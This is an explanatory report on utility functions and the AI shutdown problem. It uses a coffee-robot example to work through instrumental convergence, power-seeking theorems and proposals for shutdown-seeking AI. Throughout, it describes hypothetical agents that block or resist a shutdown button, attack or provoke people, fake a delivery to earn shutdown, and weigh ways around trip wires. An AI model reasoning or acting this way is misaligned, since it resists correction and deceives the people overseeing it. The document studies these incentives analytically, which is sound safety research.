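# Utility functions over whether an outcome occurs, and what they lead AI agents to do about shutdown

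## Background: outcomes, utility functions and branches

Decision theory describes how an agent chooses among actions when it is unsure of their consequences. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. The theory represents what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete possible course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Most wants come in degrees and compete with one another. A few are simpler and concern only whether a particular thing ever happens, such as a letter reaching its address.

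Simple goals like these are useful for studying how an AI agent would respond to people who might want to switch it off. Its response may depend on how likely its goal is to be achieved if it stops running. Shutdown here means the event after which the agent takes no further actions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the design task as building agents that shut down on request in the relevant circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

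### Histories, lotteries and expected utility

A history is a complete record of one way things could go. Formal definitions differ in what the record contains. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a sequence of the agent's observations and actions, while Thorstad uses a sequence of acts and the states that follow them. Some works use the word "trajectory" instead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), for example, distinguishes infinite trajectories from partial ones, which stop at some state after a finite number of steps. For a goal about the world, the record has to cover the world, including the parts the agent never sees.

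An agent can rarely choose exactly which history will occur, because its action leaves many histories possible, some more likely than others. A lottery is a set of possible histories, each with a probability, where the probabilities sum to 1. Lotteries can also have other lotteries as possible results. For example, a weighted coin might decide whether the agent faces lottery A or lottery B. In work on shutdown, the probabilities usually represent the agent's own uncertainty about what its actions will cause.

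The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of the possible histories, each weighted by its probability. For an action a, with P(h | a) for the probability of history h given that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × u(h), summed over all histories h

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the walker dry but means carrying it, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility of taking it is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving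 it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities as well as on their ranking.

The standard argument that an agent's preferences should fit this formula is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues restate for histories. Its first condition, completeness, is that the agent can compare any two lotteries. The second, transitivity, is that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. The third, independence, is that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the agent's preference between them. The fourth, continuity, is that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, the agent finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. Preferences meet all four conditions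 if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

Independence has well-known critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that many people violate it, without seeming irrational, in a choice problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

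### Occurrence utility functions

An occurrence utility function depends on a single fact about a history, namely whether a named outcome E occurs in it:

u(h) = 1 if E occurs in h, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

The name is a plain description and not an established term. The expected utility of such a function takes a very simple form. In the sum above, each history that contains E contributes its probability times 1, and each history without E contributes nothing. What remains is the total probability of the histories in which E occurs:

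EU(a) = P(E | a)

An agent that maximises this quantity picks the action that makes E most likely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the same calculation, a holiday in Amsterdam has utility 0 and one in Cardiff has utility 1, so a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 3/4.

The problem with the umbrella cannot arise here, because two levels of utility have only one gap between them, and its size does not affect how actions are ranked. If histories with E have utility 17 and the rest have utility 5, expected utility is 5 + 12 × P(E | a), which ranks actions exactly as before. This ranking also does not depend on the disputed independence condition, so someone who sides with Allais can still accept it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose analysis of shutdown Thorstad examines, assumes among other things that a higher chance of a preferred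 lottery is better, and that moving probability between equally good lotteries changes nothing. Together with transitivity, these two principles imply that an agent that cares only about E ranks its actions by the probability of E.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes the closest formal precedent, a "goal-seeking" agent. Its utility is 1 at the moment it achieves its goal and 0 at every other moment, and it can achieve the goal at most once. Each step of delay halves the value of success. A pure occurrence utility function has no such discount, so coffee at noon is as good as coffee at nine unless the designer writes a deadline into E ("coffee arrives before ten").

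Some goals look similar but lead to different choices, such as a goal that counts how much of E there is. Suppose one plan yields one cup of coffee with probability 0.9, and a riskier plan yields three cups with probability 0.5 and otherwise none. An agent that counts cups chooses the riskier plan, which yields 1.5 cups on average, compared with 0.9 for the first. An agent that cares only whether any coffee arrives chooses the first plan, because it is more likely to produce some. The paperclip maximiser, a common example in discussions of AI risk, is like the agent that counts cups, since it wants as many paperclips as it can get.

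Rewards collected over time are different again. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, the value of a history is usually a sum of rewards received at successive steps. Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences over histories such sums can express. They add a fifth condition to the usual four, and prove that the utility of a history with first step t and continuation h then has the form

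u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much everything after it counts. An occurrence utility function fits this form whenever a single recognisable step marks the arrival of E. Give that step a reward of 1 and a γ of 0, and give every other step a reward of 0 and a γ of 1. The total comes to 1 if E ever happens and 0 if it never does, however long the history runs. The γ of 0 does the important work, because it cancels whatever comes after the first success. Replace it with 1, and the agent earns another point for every further delivery, so that more running time can mean more utility. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-collecting agent with control over its own inputs would, under reasonable circumstances, behave exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive.

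An agent's control over its inputs also makes it useful to distinguish a goal about the world from a goal about the agent's own experiences. Ring and Orseau define their goal-seeking agent's utility over observations only. They argue that if this agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite what it observes, it will use the box to feed itself the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal. A robot with this kind of utility function could meet its goal by seeing coffee arrive, even if no coffee had arrived.

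Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a remedy in two steps: the agent infers a model of its environment from what it has observed and done, and then computes utility from the model. Hibbard's illustration is domestic. His dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness matters to him all the same. When the goal turns on one yes-or-no fact about the world, his formula for the utility of a record of observations reduces to

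P(fact true | record) × u(true) + P(fact false | record) × u(false)

With utilities of 1 and 0, this is the probability that E has actually occurred, given everything the agent has seen. The agent then gains nothing from a faked observation, provided its model includes the faking. Hibbard supports the approach with two worked examples but gives no general proof, and a designer still has to specify E so that the agent can find it in a model it learns for itself. In this report, an occurrence utility function depends on whether E occurs in the world.

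### Futures without the agent

An outcome can occur in the middle of a history and leave no trace at the end. For example, coffee might be delivered at nine and drunk, and by evening the world is much as it would have been without it. A utility function defined only over final states would not capture the delivery, so the function has to apply to whole histories. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over from preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. A commenter on the essay points out that earlier formal papers on shutdown had already defined utility or reward over histories.

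The drawback is that, with no limits on the utility function, the claim that an agent maximises utility over histories rules out no behaviour. The essay's example is a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and then back again. Even this customer could be maximising utility, if they enjoy making the waiter run. The claim that an agent maximises an occurrence utility function does rule out some behaviour, because someone specifies E in advance. But if E is "the agent does precisely what it in fact does", the claim again rules out nothing.

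Because the function is defined over whole histories, it can rank futures in which the agent no longer runs. People often rank futures in which they are dead. They make wills, and a parent can prefer to die rather than let a child die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the parent's case to show that expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences. The formula does not require the agent to be around to enjoy the result. A history in which a robot shuts down at ten and a colleague brings the coffee at eleven has utility 1, while a history in which the robot runs for a century and no coffee comes has utility 0.

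If a history contains only the agent's own exchanges with its environment, it ends at shutdown, and someone has to decide how much utility to give a history that ends early. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss this problem for idealised learning agents, some of whose hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history. They observe that anyone who interprets the end of that stretch as the agent's death must assign utilities to finite histories. This choice affects how agents behave. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show that reward-driven agents seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive. An occurrence utility function over histories of the world doesn't need a separate utility for being shut down, but it does require the agent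 to have beliefs about what will happen in the world after its shutdown.

### What "branch" means

Writers on these questions use "branch" to mean different things. Ordinarily, a branch is one possible future from a given moment, like a line leading out of a chance point in a decision tree. Only one of these futures will happen, and the agent does not know which. The branch weight is how much the branch counts in the agent's evaluation. In ordinary decision theory, it is the branch's probability.

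Writers on shutdown buttons also divide possible futures into a pressed branch, in which the button is pressed, and an unpressed branch, in which it is not. Each branch contains many possible futures, so Thorstad uses the terms pressed and unpressed lotteries for the lotteries available to the agent after a press and after no press. The weight of the pressed branch is the probability of a press, which the agent may be able to change.

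Physical branches come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch.

### The coffee robot

For example, a robot's goal might be E, the arrival of coffee at a certain desk. A history then has utility 1 if it contains E and 0 if it does not. If the robot keeps running, the chance of E is 0.9 rather than 1 because the coffee machine may be out of order. If the robot shuts down, the chance is 0.1 rather than 0 because a colleague may bring a cup. The robot shuts down if and only if someone presses its shutdown button.

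The robot can leave the button alone, prevent a press, or press the button itself. These are the options in the situation that Thorstad takes from Thornley. In the general version, preventing only lowers the probability of a press and pressing only raises it. The coffee example uses the extreme values:

| What the robot does | Probability of a press |
|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 |
| Prevents the press | 0 |
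| Presses the button itself | 1 |

The pressed branch is thus a lottery with probability 0.1 on histories with coffee and 0.9 on histories without, and these probabilities are reversed in the unpressed branch. The robot knows all these figures. Handling the button uses no resources and affects the coffee only through shutdown. Thornley has to assume separately that an agent does not care in itself about whether it has interfered with the button. This is already true of the coffee robot because its utility function does not include the button.

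## Goals that an outcome should occur, and why they usually reward staying on

The coffee robot picks whichever option makes coffee most likely. If it leaves the button alone, it is equally likely to keep running or shut down, so the probability of coffee is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If it prevents the press, it will certainly keep running and the probability is 0.9. If it presses the button itself, the probability is 0.1. The robot therefore prevents the press.

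The robot would prevent the press even at some loss. Because it cares only about whether coffee arrives, the only loss that matters to it is a lower chance of coffee. Suppose it can stop the press only by wedging its tray over the button, and that carrying cups without a tray lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6. It would still block the button, because leaving the button alone gives it only a 0.5 chance of success. It will accept any reduction smaller than 0.4.

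An agent that would pay to make its shutdown less likely is shutdown-averse. One that would pay to make it more likely is shutdown-seeking, and one that would pay for neither is shutdown-neutral. For an agent with an occurrence utility function, the answer depends on the probability of E if the agent keeps running, P(E | on), and the probability of E if it shuts down, P(E | off). If p is the probability of shutdown, then

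EU = (1 − p) × P(E | on) + p × P(E | off) = P(E | on) − p × D

where D = P(E | on) − P(E | off)

If D is positive, lowering p raises expected utility, so the agent is shutdown-averse exactly when E is more likely with it running than without it. If D is negative, the agent is shutdown-seeking, and if D is zero, it is neutral. For the coffee robot, D is 0.8, so cutting p from 0.5 to 0 raises expected utility by 0.4. Even if the chance of a press were only 0.01, preventing it would still gain 0.008. The robot has this incentive without attaching any value to its own survival.

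### How the incentive changes with the goal

Small changes to the goal or to the robot's situation can shrink D, make it zero or reverse its sign. The table gives examples with illustrative numbers.

| Goal and situation | Chance of success if running | Chance of success if off | D | Attitude to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee arrives; none has arrived yet | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Averse |
| Coffee arrives; it certainly has | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neutral |
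| Coffee arrives; it probably has, and the robot can check | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | Slightly averse |
| Coffee arrives before ten; it is past ten and none came | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neutral |
| Nobody ever spills coffee on the desk; the robot guards it | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Averse |
| The robot itself never spills coffee | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 | Seeking |
| Coffee arrives; a better robot will take over after shutdown | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 | Seeking |

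Once the coffee has arrived, nothing the robot does can change that. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of an online exchange among AI researchers, Yann LeCun says that after the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and its owner can turn it off. This is correct for an occurrence goal, but a robot that valued each additional cup would still have a reason to stay on. An agent can also become neutral about shutdown before E occurs if it can no longer affect the outcome, as with someone who has posted a letter and is waiting for it to arrive.

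LeCun's point depends on the robot being certain that the cup reached the right desk. If there is a 1% chance that it went to the wrong one, a robot that stays on can check and bring another cup if necessary. Checking helps only if the robot can correct a mistake it finds. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the problem using the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. The broom's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it uses any spare resources to raise the probability further, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Another MIRI talk, *AI Alignment*, makes the related point that a utility of 1 or 0 does not imply a finite amount of effort.

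If the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, a D of 0.009 makes preventing the press worth 0.0045. Most people would ignore so small a gain because they care about other things, but the robot has nothing else to weigh it against. It will leave the button alone only if interfering puts the coffee at risk, for example through a 1% chance of knocking the cup over.

A deadline ends most of this checking, because a replacement cup at eleven doesn't count if coffee had to arrive before ten. D can reach zero even before the deadline, for example if the robot is five floors away with a minute left. But D reaches zero only if the robot is also sure of the time. If no coffee has come when the clock reads ten, and there is a 1% chance that the clock is fast and the robot still has its usual prospects, then D is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

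A goal that something should never happen is not achieved at any particular moment, so a robot that guards a desk against spills has a reason to keep running for as long as the desk exists. The sign of D reverses if the agent is itself the main danger. A robot whose only goal is that it never spills coffee can guarantee success by shutting down, even though its goal does not mention shutdown. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a fictional AI that starts out wanting only paperclips and changes its own goals to include human welfare. It later suspects that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to change it back, and considers destroying itself to rule this out. It decides against this because the danger is too unlikely to justify losing everything else it could achieve.

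Replacement makes a robot shutdown-seeking only if the robot is confident that the replacement will come. Let r be the probability that a better robot takes over after shutdown, and suppose that otherwise E depends on the colleague. Then P(E | off) = 0.95r + 0.1(1 − r), which exceeds 0.9 only when r is above about 0.94. The replacement must also have the same goal. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that even systems with many copies will usually want to preserve themselves, because they are surer of their own commitment to their utility function than of anyone else's.

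An agent can also raise P(E | off) by making helpers. In MIRI's version of *Fantasia*, the broom makes other brooms so that the cauldron will be full even if something happens to the original. The more reliable the helpers are, the closer D comes to zero, and the weaker the first broom's incentive to avoid shutdown. But its owner gains little from this, because switching off the first broom no longer stops the water.

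### The instrumental convergence argument

The coffee robot's aversion to shutdown is instrumental, meaning that it avoids shutdown only as a means to something else. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied this reasoning to a chess robot in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016), he condenses it to the argument that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess while it is off. In Omohundro's usual version, the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, so, like a robot that counts cups, it always has a reason to stay on.

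In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. The machine realises that it will fail if someone switches it off first, so it acquires the subgoal of disabling the off-switch. Russell expects the same of AI systems with "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer (2026) quotes this passage in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and stresses the words "more or less", because an AI whose goal is to be off would be an exception. Several rows of the table are exceptions too.

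The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad sets out the application to shutdown in three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, agents would increase their chances of achieving the goal by preserving themselves.
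2. So, for a wide range of goals and situations, agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So, for a wide range of goals and situations, agents with those goals are likely to avoid shutdown.

For occurrence goals, the first step amounts to the claim that D is usually positive. We can expect this because people give an agent a task when they think it will make the result more likely. A coffee robot is worth switching on because it improves the chance of coffee, and that also gives it a reason to stay on, at least until it has finished.

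The first step leads to the second only if the agent knows that D is positive and has a way to prevent shutdown that gains it more than it loses. In the debate with LeCun, Russell describes a toy model that meets these conditions. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some probability of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. However small that probability is, the best policy includes pressing the button. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation". The neuroscientist Tony Zador objects that attacking people would be risky for any robot that was not omnipotent, because the people would retaliate.

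Both are right about their own cases. Suppose that an attempt to stop the button from being pressed fails with probability x, and that failure leads to certain shutdown. The chance of coffee is then 0.9 − 0.8x if the robot makes the attempt and 0.9 − 0.8p if it leaves the button alone, where p is the chance of shutdown without resistance. The robot should therefore resist only if x is less than p. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of being shut down, it should resist only if resistance fails less than 1 time in 100. Russell's agent always resists because its button never fails. A positive D means that the agent would rather stay on, but whether it acts on that preference also depends on how likely resistance is to succeed.

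The third step treats avoiding shutdown as a kind of self-preservation, which it normally is. The step can fail for an agent that thinks of its copies as itself, since such an agent could preserve itself while one copy shuts down.

### Agents with several goals

Thorstad's first objection is that an agent may have many final goals. Self-preservation might help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we would have to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each. The first step of the argument would therefore have to be a claim about whole sets of goals, and Thorstad finds no adequate defence of that stronger claim.

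Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that does pursue something may also pursue it only so far, just as most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

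These objections don't apply to the coffee robot, which has only one goal, but they would if it had a second. Suppose its utility is 1 for coffee, minus a penalty c if it interferes with the button. Its expected utility is 0.9 − c if it prevents the press and 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, so any penalty above 0.4 stops it from interfering. A penalty above 1 would be enough whatever the probabilities, because interfering can't raise the chance of E by more than 1. No fixed penalty is always enough for an agent whose utility is the number of cups, because the prospect of enough extra cups can outweigh it.

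LeCun also suggests safeguard terms in the debate. He thinks only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine open-ended goals without them, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. But these terms are hard to write. For example, a penalty for touching the button does not discourage the robot from talking its owner out of pressing it. MIRI makes the same complaint about the broom, whose utility function leaves out the flooded workshop and many other things its owner cares about.

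MIRI also responds to the point about many goals, arguing that an agent with consistent preferences has one utility function, so its goals and their weights amount to a single, more complicated goal. Such an agent still has an overall preference about shutdown, but this doesn't show that it prefers to stay on, which is what Thorstad disputes. Working out D is enough to determine the preference of an agent with a single occurrence goal, but if the agent has several goals, someone also has to find out the weights.

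Thorstad thinks the weights in advanced systems may well be reasonable, because language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that a model can fill in values its instructions leave out. It is weaker evidence about how a model would act on a long task with real tools. Shutdown experiments are more informative about that than a model's answers to questions.

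### What the power-seeking theorems prove

If nobody knows an agent's goals, one might try to count the possible goals that favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less.

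Suppose, for example, a running agent can settle permanently in state A or state B, and shutdown is a third state, which it can never leave. There are six ways to assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the three states, one to each. In four of them A or B has the highest reward, so a patient agent stays on, and in the other two the agent shuts down. With nine states to settle in instead of two, the agent would stay on in nine-tenths of the possible assignments.

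Turner and colleagues generalise this by comparing the courses an agent can follow from each state. They describe a course by how much time the agent spends in each state, discounting later visits. One state offers at least as many options as another if its set of courses contains a copy of the other's, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the other's set into part of its own. The only course from shutdown is to remain shut down, so the set for almost any other state contains a copy of it.

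They then define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't control. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

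Thorstad states two of the resulting theorems in simplified form. The first is that a state with more options in this sense has at least as much power for most reward functions. The second is that if two actions lead to regions the agent cannot reach in any other way, and one region contains a copy of the other, then going to the larger region is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we start with any beliefs about the agent's reward function and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller one.

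Since shutdown is usually a single permanent state in these models, the second theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues describe only optimal policies, and leave extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for later work. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

Their models include something close to an occurrence goal, a reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. The agent shuts down if that state is shutdown, and stays on if only a running agent can reach it. There are usually many more states of the second kind. However, a single shutdown state cannot represent what happens in the world after the agent is off, such as a colleague bringing coffee. This sets P(E | off) to zero for every goal except shutdown itself, which makes staying on look better than it sometimes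 is.

### Thorstad's challenges to the theorems

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but questions what it shows about AI. One of his objections is that the theorems concern the wrong premise. He is examining the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is a different and stronger claim than that they will tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, which could be to help humanity or save the whales. This is a fair criticism of the argument about catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the result about shutdown.

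His next challenge, which does affect that result, replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the second theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case there is an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them like shutdown, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

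The coffee robot would take the second view. Dreamland has no coffee to deliver, so going there is as bad for the robot's goal as shutting down, no matter how many kinds of sheep Dreamland has. The robot avoids both because staying in the office and continuing to work makes coffee more likely. Thorstad is right that counting states is unreliable, but D does not depend on the number of states.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about any particular agent. He describes an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to every other state, so it will shut down. Swapping the 3 with the reward of some other state would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the rewards it has. The shuffled versions matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad says it isn't luck that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, even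 though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to perform optimally in training. These candidate functions can assign any rewards to situations that never came up in training, and in some of these situations most of the candidates favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because trained systems learn general features of situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

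*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about AI designers, although what matters is which goals the designers' choices will produce. Thorstad also reports a result from *Instrumental Convergence?*, in which the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine what agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. By Thorstad's account, the only aims that many such agents would share are keeping their options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

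The best reply is based on the goals that people have reason to give machines, rather than on random goals. Developers want systems that get things done in the world, and for most such tasks the system's help makes success more likely, so D is positive until the task is finished. On this view, agents tend to avoid shutdown because they are selected for usefulness, and there is no need to count reward functions. Thorstad can answer that developers also select for good behaviour, and that the same training teaches a system to care about what people want. The disagreement is then about how well developers do this.

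Russell cites Facebook as evidence that people can give a system the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell replied that this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. For LeCun, the episode shows that people can correct an objective when problems appear. But Facebook's system had no incentive to keep its old objective, and a more capable agent might. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

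## Goals whose outcome is the agent's own shutdown

An agent can be shutdown-seeking by accident, like the robot whose only goal is never to spill coffee. Some researchers propose building such agents on purpose, by making shutdown the outcome E.

If E is "I am shut down", the coffee robot's expected utility is simply the probability of a press, and the ranking of its options reverses:

| What the robot does | Expected utility if E is coffee | Expected utility if E is shutdown |
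|---|---|---|
| Prevents the press | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Presses the button itself | 0.1 | 1 |

D is now 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest value it can take. The robot would press the button even if doing so left no chance of coffee.

Under the conditions of Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons, an agent that prefers the lottery it faces if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and one that prefers the lottery it faces if the button is pressed will reliably press it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) counts both behaviors as failures because he wants agents that neither prevent nor cause a press. Thorstad does not prohibit agents from causing a press, since he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

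The goal "I am shut down" has no deadline. If the robot is sure that its owner will switch it off this evening, it expects E to occur even if it keeps running until then. D is then 0, and the robot has no reason to press the button or do anything else. The goal motivates the robot only while it is unsure whether it will eventually be shut down.

### Earning shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making use of that doubt. Developers would train an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown, place it where it cannot shut itself down, and let it shut down once it has completed a task for them. The AI's goal is of no use to anyone else, but people benefit from the task it does to reach that goal. Goldstein and Robinson call this "beneficial goal misalignment", in contrast to the usual aim of giving an AI the same goals as people.

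The barrier to shutdown should be one that a dangerous ability would overcome. For example, developers worried about hacking can make an AI earn its shutdown but leave the off-switch open to hacking, so that one that learns to hack can shut itself down.

Let e be the chance that the AI ends up off if it does the task, and f the chance that it ends up off if it tries to force its way to the switch. If it can try only one, it does the task when e is greater than f. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has promised to switch it off once coffee arrives. The robot has a 0.9 chance of bringing coffee, and there is a 0.95 chance that the owner will keep the promise, so e is 0.855. If f is 0.2, the robot makes coffee. If it learns something that raises f to 0.95, it goes for the switch. An owner with a record of breaking promises can have the same effect, even if the switch is as well guarded as before.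 If the chance that the owner will keep the promise is only 0.2, e falls to 0.18, and the robot goes for the switch even though f is still 0.2.

The comparison changes if the robot can try both. If a failed attempt to force shutdown carries no penalty, the robot ends up off with probability e + f − ef, or 0.884, whichever it tries first. It has no deadline, so it has no reason to start with the coffee. The owner can give it a reason by withdrawing the offer after any attempt to force shutdown. Trying force first then gives a 0.2 probability of shutdown, while making coffee first and trying force only if the owner doesn't shut it down still gives 0.884. But to carry out this threat, the owner would have to keep running a machine that has just tried to break through its barrier.

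### The claimed safety benefits

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing for a machine, but developers could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold. They could train the AI in an environment with a shutdown button and give it a large reward for each press. They could use the same goal for any task, changing only the condition for lifting the barrier to shutdown.

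But that condition still has to describe the task. A commenter on *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a draft that Goldstein and Robinson posted for discussion in 2023, objects that an AI with a task to complete before shutdown still has most of the standard alignment problems. If the owner shuts the robot down when the coffee appears to have arrived, a robot that can fake a delivery will do so if that is easier. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that was supposed to learn to pick up a ball but instead learned to fool the people judging it by hovering its hand in front of the ball.

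Another claimed benefit of a shutdown goal is that it helps prevent what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment, in which an agent keeps using resources to make sure it has succeeded. They trace entrenchment to three conditions: the agent maximises expected utility, it never gives any possible event a probability of zero, and it values only meeting its goal, not exceeding it. An agent with an occurrence goal can easily meet all three. But an agent that has shut down can't keep checking. It is also hard for an agent to believe wrongly that it has shut down because, as Descartes pointed out, anything that is thinking can be sure that it exists.

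Any entrenchment would therefore have to come before the attempt. An AI might worry that its one attempt will fail and disempower people first to improve its chances. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block the AI, so a reasonable attempt at the switch is more reliable. That depends on how well the switch works. Suppose it works with probability 0.99, and preparation would raise this to 0.999 but might lead people to block the AI for good. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the chance of being blocked is below about 0.9%. If the switch works only half the time and preparation would still raise this to 0.999, preparing is worthwhile even at a 49% chance of being blocked.

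Goldstein and Robinson add that people who notice an AI trying to disempower them can let it shut down. This would end the danger, but an AI that expects people to respond this way has less to lose by trying to disempower them.

They consider the trip wire the proposal's biggest advantage. If the AI develops a dangerous ability, it uses that ability to shut itself down, which alerts the developers even if they aren't constantly monitoring it. Conitzer points out that an AI usually has a reason to avoid setting off a trip wire, but this one has a reason to set it off.

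One worry is that the AI would have a special reason to develop the abilities its developers fear. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that it would have a stronger reason than other AIs, because such abilities are useful for most goals. In their draft, they also consider a conditional goal, "shut down if you can", which they read as "either do not develop the dangerous ability, or shut down". An AI without the ability has already achieved this goal, so it doesn't need to develop the ability. For the same reason, it has nothing to gain from working in exchange for being shut down, so it would need some other goal to motivate it to work.

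### Provoking people

Goldstein and Robinson report that Nate Soares and colleagues objected to shutdown-seeking agents in 2015 because such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. A commenter in the forum discussion says that making people angry is easier than succeeding at most of the hard tasks they would want a powerful AI to do. If throwing a cup at the owner has a 0.99 chance of getting the coffee robot switched off, and making coffee has a 0.855 chance, the robot does better by throwing the cup. People normally switch off a misbehaving machine to protect themselves, but switching off this robot would achieve its goal.

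Another commenter replies that any AI whose goal depends on what people do might threaten them. The first commenter answers that an AI that wants money for a staples factory has some reason not to threaten to blow up a building, because the threat could get it shut down. That reason doesn't apply to a shutdown-seeking AI, since it wants to be shut down.

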